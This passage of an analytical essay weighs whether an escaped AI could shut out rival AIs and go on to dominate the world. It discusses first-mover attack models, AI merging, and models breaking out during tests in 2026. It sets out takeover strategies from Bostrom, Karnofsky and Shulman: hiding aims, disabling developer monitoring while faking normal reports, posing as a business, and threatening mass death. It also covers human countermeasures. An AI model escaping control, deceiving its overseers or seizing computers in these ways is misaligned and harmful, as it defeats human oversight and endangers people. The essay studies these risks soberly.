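In the model, an attack permanently disempowers any opponent that has not finished its defence. The first AI can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The second is safe after the lag plus its own takeoff time and defence time. Both AIs have the same takeoff time, which cancels out, so the first AI dominates if its attack time is shorter than the lag plus the second AI's defence time.

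For example, if an attack takes ten days and a defence takes six, a second AI that lags by three days is ready on day nine and survives, but one that lags by five days is ready on day eleven, which is too late. The rule favours the first AI because the second AI's lag is added to the time it needs to prepare its defence.

The result depends heavily on how long the lag, the attack and the defence last. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate that one AI almost certainly dominates when the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack 6 and the defence 3. When the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3, the chance that one AI dominates is about 0.3 per cent. They tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences, citing Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that attackers do better when neither side has searched hard for flaws.

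If an AI must first build up its strength, its attack time could be much longer than a single break-in takes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on AISI's test network took 15 hours, but a break-in like that would not permanently disable a rival developer. If the AI needed all ten million machines in the earlier example, and its machines doubled weekly, its attack time would be 20 weeks or more. With a lag of one month, it would then dominate only if the second AI needed at least about 16 weeks to defend itself.

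Slowing both attack and defence helps the second AI, provided the lag stays the same. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, attack time is 100, defence time 50 and lag time 51, so the first AI wins narrowly because the second is not ready until 101. If scarce resources make attack and defence each take 50 per cent longer, the attack takes 150 but the second AI is ready after 126. Strict identity checks on people who rent cloud computers might slow both sides in this way.

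The simple model assumes that the first AI attacks as soon as it can. In a more realistic version, it attacks only if it expects to gain. Suppose the AI values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 40 and a failed attack at 0. It will then attack if its chance of winning is above 40 per cent. If people or other AIs could punish a failed attack enough to lower its value to −60, the AI would need a chance above about 63 per cent. If a failed attack were no worse than waiting, it would attack with any chance of winning.

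An AI that is unsure whether it is first has more reason to defend itself. An escaped AI could easily be unsure, because another might have been hiding for months. If it has a 90 per cent chance of beating an AI that escaped later and no chance against one that escaped earlier, and thinks its rival is equally likely to be either, its chance of winning is 45 per cent. More rivals lower the odds further. If it has an independent 90 per cent chance of beating each of ten rivals, its chance of beating them all is about 35 per cent.

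Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's most questionable assumption is that a defence always works once finished and never works before then. Under this assumption, being stronger helps the leader only by changing the timing. Bostrom thought strength mattered because a leader whose takeoff speeds up can become far more capable than its follower. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave open whether his view or theirs is more realistic.

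They also doubt that the model fits a conflict between an AI and humanity, which they think would be more like a conventional war. The model is therefore relevant to whether the first AI could shut out other AIs, but much less relevant to whether it could defeat everyone else.

### Several AIs that could each win

In *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* (August 2019), Wei Dai suggested that more than one party could hold a decisive advantage at the same time. Dai considered an economy that runs on many specialised AI services, a large share of which depend on the same low-level service. Whoever controlled that service could corrupt it so that much of the world's thinking suddenly served the controller's goals. Several low-level services could be in this position at once, under different controllers.

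Several controllers might each be able to win, but only by acting before the others. Two escaped AIs could be in this position if one had compromised a maker of widely used software and the other a large cloud provider. A three-month head start would then matter little, because the later AI could still strike first. Each would also have a reason to strike early, for fear that the other would.

Two rival AIs might do better to bargain than to fight. Suppose they have 100 machines between them, and a fight would destroy 20 and leave the rest to the winner. If the stronger AI has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it can expect to end up with an average of 64 machines, and its opponent with 16. Both would do better under any peaceful split that gives the stronger AI between 64 and 84 machines.

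Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that bargains to avoid a fight between AIs would fail. They rely on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational opponents may still fight if they have reasons to mislead each other about their strength or cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. A weaker AI that hands over some of its machines cannot be sure that the stronger one won't attack anyway.

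Merging could avoid this problem. The mailing-list post *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with what the other side hides. Companies that merge avoid some of these difficulties, but have to keep managers and staff working for the common good. Two AIs could merge by building a third whose goals combine their own, which might be much easier than merging companies.

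Combining two AIs' goals in a new AI could still be difficult. Present AIs have no explicit list of goals to combine, and their developers can only partly read what the weights encode. Each AI would need to check that the new one really served both of them. AIs that can copy themselves anywhere are also harder to hold to an agreement than people or companies are, because each would need to check that the other had not kept a secret copy of itself.

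If AIs can merge, the ones that people control may be at a disadvantage. Dai argued in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with one that does not. Escaped AIs could then merge with each other but not with the AIs defending against them. A second escape soon after the first would make a single winner less likely but would not necessarily help people.

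### How close rivals were in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all broken out during tests. No developer's models were far ahead of the others at reaching outside systems.

Breakouts may be much more frequent than full escapes. If breakouts happen at random, once every two months on average, there is a 22 per cent chance that no second AI breaks out within three months of the first. If only one breakout in ten becomes a full escape, there is an 86 per cent chance that no second AI fully escapes within three months of the first. Full escapes can therefore be far apart even when several developers are equally capable, though those developers' other AIs could help to search for the first one that escaped.

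More direct evidence about the gap between leading companies comes from cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep data private and prove who sent it. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had promptly told the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

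Near-simultaneous discoveries are evidence against a lone first mover, because they suggest that when one company's AI finds a new way in, another company's AI will soon find one too. Suppose two companies' AIs made such discoveries within three months of each other. If the second company took two months on average to match the first, it would do so within three months about 78 per cent of the time. If the average were a year, it would do so only about 22 per cent of the time. The observation would therefore favour the two-month average over the one-year average by about three and a half to one.

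This probably overstates how close the companies usually are. They withheld the exact dates and did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. There would also have been no joint statement if only one of them had found any. Anthropic had already published two attacks that its researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One was on a digital signature scheme called HAWK, and the other was on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, but competitors could learn from them where to look.

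An AI would also find it unusually hard to stop a rival from exploiting a weakness in the mathematics of cryptography. It can repair a faulty program on one computer, but to replace a cryptographic method it must change every system that has to communicate with that computer. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the new standards over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Until the rest of the world's systems have moved, a second AI that found the same weakness could exploit it too.

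Open-weight models are further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI estimated that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January. The gap in hacking is probably wider. In mid-2026, AISI estimated it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry later put it at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used the newer GLM-5.3.

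These comparisons use models that companies have released to the public or selected partners. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A developer that hides its advances, like the hoarding leader in Kokotajlo's model, could be further ahead than anyone outside knows. But the leading companies seem close to one another. In April 2026, both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave AISI some of the largest jumps in AI hacking ability it has measured.

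A lead of a few months can let an escaped AI capture far more computers than its rivals, even if it is only slightly more capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies the head-start formula to the length of tasks that AIs can complete with a 50% success rate. This length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, and open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, so the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model could. In 4.4 months, an escaped AI that doubled its number of computers every week could multiply them more than 500,000-fold, if enough were available.

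Even a small gap in ability may matter near a threshold. On AISI's hardest test network, about four months of progress separated a model that always failed from one that always succeeded. Defenders may also need longer to prepare than the gap lasts. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI.

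Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's rule gives a rough idea of which rivals a first mover could shut out. A first mover whose attack takes 20 weeks would defeat an open-weight AI that is four months behind if that AI needs more than about three weeks to defend itself. It would defeat a leading company's AI that is two weeks behind only if that AI needs more than 18 weeks. A first mover could therefore plausibly defeat the AIs that criminals can download, but it would have much more difficulty with those of its developer's closest competitors.

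## Would control of computers amount to control of the world?

An AI that shut out its rivals and controlled ten million computers could see, change or stop whatever those computers did, and run more copies of itself on them. It would still not own land or command soldiers. Whether it could go on to rule the world would depend on how much people rely on machines they cannot quickly replace or switch off, and on what the AI could persuade or force people to do for it.

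### Damage, threats and domination

People who discuss an AI takeover of the internet often run three outcomes together.

| Outcome | What the AI must be able to do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Great economic damage | Disable or misuse many machines | Days |
| Power to threaten society | Cause mass deaths, or threaten them credibly | Until people remove the threat |
| Lasting domination | Stop anyone from displacing it, and keep itself supplied | Indefinitely |

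Amodei's figure for his persistent botnet, hundreds of billions of dollars, belongs in the first row. The world economy produces roughly $300 billion a day, so the botnet would cost perhaps one to three days of output. Societies have survived far worse. The Covid pandemic cut world output by about 3 per cent in 2020, and the World Health Organization linked it to nearly 15 million extra deaths in two years. That exceeds the 10 million deaths in Sotala's definition of a catastrophe, yet no major state collapsed.

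An AI would not need a brilliant strategy to do this much damage. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told Sabin that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption. To threaten society, an AI would have to affect things that keep people alive. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) lists electricity grids, water and transport among the possible targets. The AI would also have to be able to strike again, because a government has little reason to give in to an attacker that has already done all the damage it can.

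Dominating humanity is different from wiping it out. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out humanity would be harder than many people assume. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI already in control would be in no hurry, since people would probably never regain control. If so, the difficulty of killing everyone would not prevent an AI from ruling them, but this argument assumes that the AI has already gained control.

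### Three arguments for domination

*Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading guide as Grace's discussion of decisive advantage, summarises Bostrom's scenario in four phases. First, researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. Second, the AI takes over most of that work and improves explosively. Third, it prepares in secret, making a robust long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and escaping if it needs to. Fourth, it carries out the plan openly.

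Bostrom's argument depends on the AI becoming extremely capable, hiding its aims while it prepares, and preparing so well that nobody can stop the last phase. He calls an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI with several superpowers, including in strategy and weapons research, could very plausibly take over, but assuming that it has them already assumes most of that conclusion. An AI that is only excellent at hacking has not reached Bostrom's third phase, in which the AI prepares in secret.

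Seizing computers on a large scale would also make it hard for an AI to stay hidden. According to MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, a superintelligence would avoid alarming anyone until it was confident that a first strike would succeed. In Dai's strategy, however, the AI attacks better-defended computing centres well before it can defeat the world.

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, does without superintelligence. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, rests on four premises:

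1. An AI can do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer.
2. Training such an AI takes far more computation than running it.
3. The copies coordinate against people.
4. They find somewhere to run where people cannot shut them down.

Karnofsky gets his numbers from the second premise. He assumes that training takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run 300 million copies for one year, a number equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and grow to billions.

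But this workforce would start out on the developer's hardware. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 calculations a second. On Karnofsky's assumptions, an escaped AI that captured 100,000 of these chips could run about a million copies of itself. It would need 30 million chips to run 300 million copies.

Karnofsky describes two worlds in which the argument might apply. In the first, people have put AIs to work throughout the economy, and most of those AIs turn against people together. The first AI to escape matters there mainly if the others join it, and they might not, because AIs would have difficulty trusting one another's promises. In the second, people have kept human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computers. A single AI could hack enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies and grow on rented machines with little competition. The second world is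 closer to the claim about a first mover, but less like the world of 2026, in which companies already run AI on an enormous scale.

Carl Shulman, who imagined the escaped AI Alice with Xu, gives people a much larger role in his scenario. In Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, he starts from the fact that developers control their AIs through software. An AI that could hack the servers it runs on could disable the monitoring while its developer kept receiving reports that all was well. It would still have no physical force, so before bargaining it would take actions that need more knowledge than equipment, such as stealing money, hiring people under false pretences and developing a weapon of mass destruction.

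Shulman does not think theft could pay for a takeover, since even tens of billions of dollars would not be enough to build a nation's army. The AI would also have to bargain. A credible threat of mass killing might stop governments from destroying the AI's servers, while an offer of advanced technology might persuade a country that was falling behind to provide land, workers and protection. Shulman compares this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which local allies made up the overwhelming majority of the forces that overthrew the Aztecs.

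Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to accept the AI's offer. Shulman answered that each might fear that another would accept first. His argument therefore depends on distrust between states as well as the AI's ability. It would fail if the major powers kept an agreement to refuse all such offers, or if the AI could not make its threat believable.

Shulman also responds to the example of Afghanistan, where a large technological lead did not bring lasting control. He notes that billions of smartphones have cameras and microphones. An AI with enough computing power could use them to watch everyone and detect a rebellion as it began. This is the closest that control of computers comes to control of people, but the AI would also need armed people or machines to act on what it detected.

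In 2023 Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. That estimate includes takeovers without an escape, as in the first scenario he discusses, where the AI stays on the servers it is supposed to be on and people keep paying for them.

### Electricity, staff and spare parts

Shulman thinks a takeover would be most vulnerable in its earliest stages, because large data centres are few and easy to identify. One with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. An intruder can hide what the chips are calculating but not how much electricity they use, and the owner or the power company can cut the supply.

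The shortage of spare parts would take longer to matter. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days, equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chips a year. If each fault disabled a chip for good and nobody replaced it, a data centre would still have more than 60 per cent of its chips after five years. Cooling systems and power equipment would probably fail sooner without technicians. An AI could therefore survive a break in the supply of chips much more easily than a strike by maintenance staff.

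Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that the need for models and computing power puts AI swarms on "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Companies can cut off a swarm that uses their commercial models, and a swarm that uses open models still has to find hardware. A swarm that stole hardware wouldn't have to pay for it, but someone would still have to keep it running.

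An AI that wrecked the economy would also wreck its own supply of electricity and parts, so, as Sotala pointed out, it would need to be able to rebuild. Shulman imagines a "seed", a compact set of machines that could make more machines and eventually restore industry. An AI with such a seed might not care if a war destroyed most of its copies, and threats of retaliation would deter it much less. But Shulman calls such a seed an extreme technological demand, because making computer chips now takes a huge network of suppliers. Until an AI had something like a seed, it would depend on the people it was trying to defeat.

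### Pulling the plug on the internet

People could also try to cut the AI's connections. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers how the United States might do this worldwide at short notice. The United States could try to shut down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the 13 root servers at the top of that system have their headquarters there. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could store the numerical addresses and use them directly.

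Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough and much harder. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks join, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private lines would still carry some of it.

After such a shutdown, complete copies of the AI in separate data centres could keep working but would struggle to spread or coordinate. Vermeer stresses that a shutdown would contain the AI without removing it, and that people would have to organise its removal without the internet. The shutdown would also harm hospitals, banks and water companies, so a government might delay it until the AI had spread much further. Vermeer also considers destroying electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth. Covering a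 tenth of the world's land might take 150 explosions, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a war.

These are ways of attacking an AI everywhere at once. If people knew which machines it was using, they could cut the power to a data centre or a region, which would do far less harm.

RAND has also tested how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior members of the American government during a huge cyberattack. They learned that AI agents out of human control were responsible only in the second turn, about a week later in the game. Before that, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that an AI that had spread so far might be nearly impossible to counter.

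The exercise is poor evidence that an AI could spread that far, because that was a premise given to the players. It is better evidence of how the AI's opponents might lose a week, since an AI that could make its attack look like China's would have a good chance of setting them against each other.

Armed forces keep some of their most important systems off the internet, which makes an attack harder but not impossible. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, got into the offline systems of an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a USB stick, and damaged about a thousand centrifuges. But Iran replaced the centrifuges and kept control of the plant. An intruder that wants to command an army must also get soldiers to obey it, and to keep obeying after their officers discover the deception.

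### Staying useful or staying hidden

An AI could get around many of these obstacles by giving people no reason to fight it. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could buy property and rent servers in their own names, so that an AI "headquarters" would look like an ordinary business. Or AIs on a company's servers could appear to work hard for the company while using the machines for themselves. People would then supply the electricity, replace the chips and perhaps build the robots the AI needed.

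Hiding inside a business is a good answer to the problem of supply, but it slows the AI down. The AI can use only the resources that the business would plausibly need, and its rivals keep improving while it waits. Shulman points out that AIs still under human control would have to keep producing work that people rated highly, including plans for preventing an AI rebellion. He calls their position "astonishingly difficult" compared with that of human revolutionaries.

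The answer also changes the claim, because an AI that wins by being useful gets most of its power from what people give it. It would use hacked computers to start out or to avoid detection. Like the AIs that Kokotajlo and Sotala imagine working through a corporation, it would not have to escape.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

An accident in 2024 showed how much damage a single supplier can cause. On 19 July the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, yet their failure grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices. Ortutay notes that the failure exposed how heavily the world depends on a few providers. The insurance company Parametrix put the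 direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

Most organisations recovered quickly, though staff had to restart many of the computers in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 per cent of its Windows installations were running again within six days, and about 99 per cent within ten. Delta Air Lines took longer to recover than its competitors and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

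An attack could be much worse than the CrowdStrike accident. CrowdStrike knew what had gone wrong and published repair instructions within hours, whereas an AI could destroy backups, use several flaws at once and attack again during the repairs. If people needed ten days to repair the damage from each attack and the AI could launch another every week, they would never catch up.

But computers that keep crashing are also useless to the attacker. An AI that had captured CrowdStrike's update system could have crashed 8.5 million machines or quietly taken them over, but it could not have run copies of itself on the ones it crashed. The repairs also depended on people being able to physically reach the computers, an advantage they would keep in a conflict with an AI that had no robots. After hackers cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within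 hours by operating the switches by hand.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It also had by far the world's largest economy. Yet it did not take control of the world, and the Soviet Union felt safe enough to blockade West Berlin for nearly 11 months from June 1948.

One explanation is that the United States could not turn its lead into domination. It had only 13 atomic bombs in the middle of 1947 and 50 a year later. It kept none assembled, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet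 Union surrender or prevent its army from advancing into western Europe.

The other explanation is restraint. After the war the United States sent most of its soldiers home, and in 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. A government set on ruling the world would have kept its army and built bombs faster, so the United States lacked the means partly because of its own restraint. NSC 68, a policy paper written for President Truman in 1950, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union both because it would probably not force a surrender and because many Americans would find it repugnant.

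The Americans also overestimated how long they had. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. The American stockpile was growing quickly by then, but the monopoly was over. An escaped AI could make the same mistake about a rival in a private laboratory.

An AI cannot be relied on to show restraint. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, warn that a rogue AI would have different motives from people and might be impossible to deter. The limits on what the bombs could achieve are more relevant. The United States could destroy cities but could not have occupied and governed the Soviet Union. Similarly, being able to disable power grids would not enable an AI to govern a country. Copies of the AI could do an occupying government's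 paperwork and surveillance, but it would still need a way to use force on the ground, and it would start without the territory, factories and allies that the United States had.

### How far the evidence goes

Of the three outcomes, great economic damage is the best supported. CrowdStrike accidentally caused billions of dollars in losses, and AIs can already break into company networks on their own. Causing hundreds of billions in losses would require a larger or more persistent attack, but not a new kind of capability.

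An AI could plausibly gain the power to threaten society, but this is less well supported. Essential services depend on computers that intruders can reach, and a long series of attacks on those services could kill many people. However, nobody has shown that an AI could keep control of a power grid or water system while engineers tried to take it back, and the attack in Ukraine suggests that operators who can work by hand recover quickly. A weapon of mass destruction would make the threat far more serious, but the AI would have to develop and produce one in addition to seizing computers.

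Lasting domination would require abilities greater than those of everyone else combined, a very large population of AIs acting together, or enough human allies to supply what the AI lacks. None of the break-ins of 2026 tested any of these, so the claim that an AI could achieve lasting domination still rests on argument. That argument would be much stronger if robots could run power stations, data centres and chip factories without people, or if governments gave AIs direct control of large automated armies.
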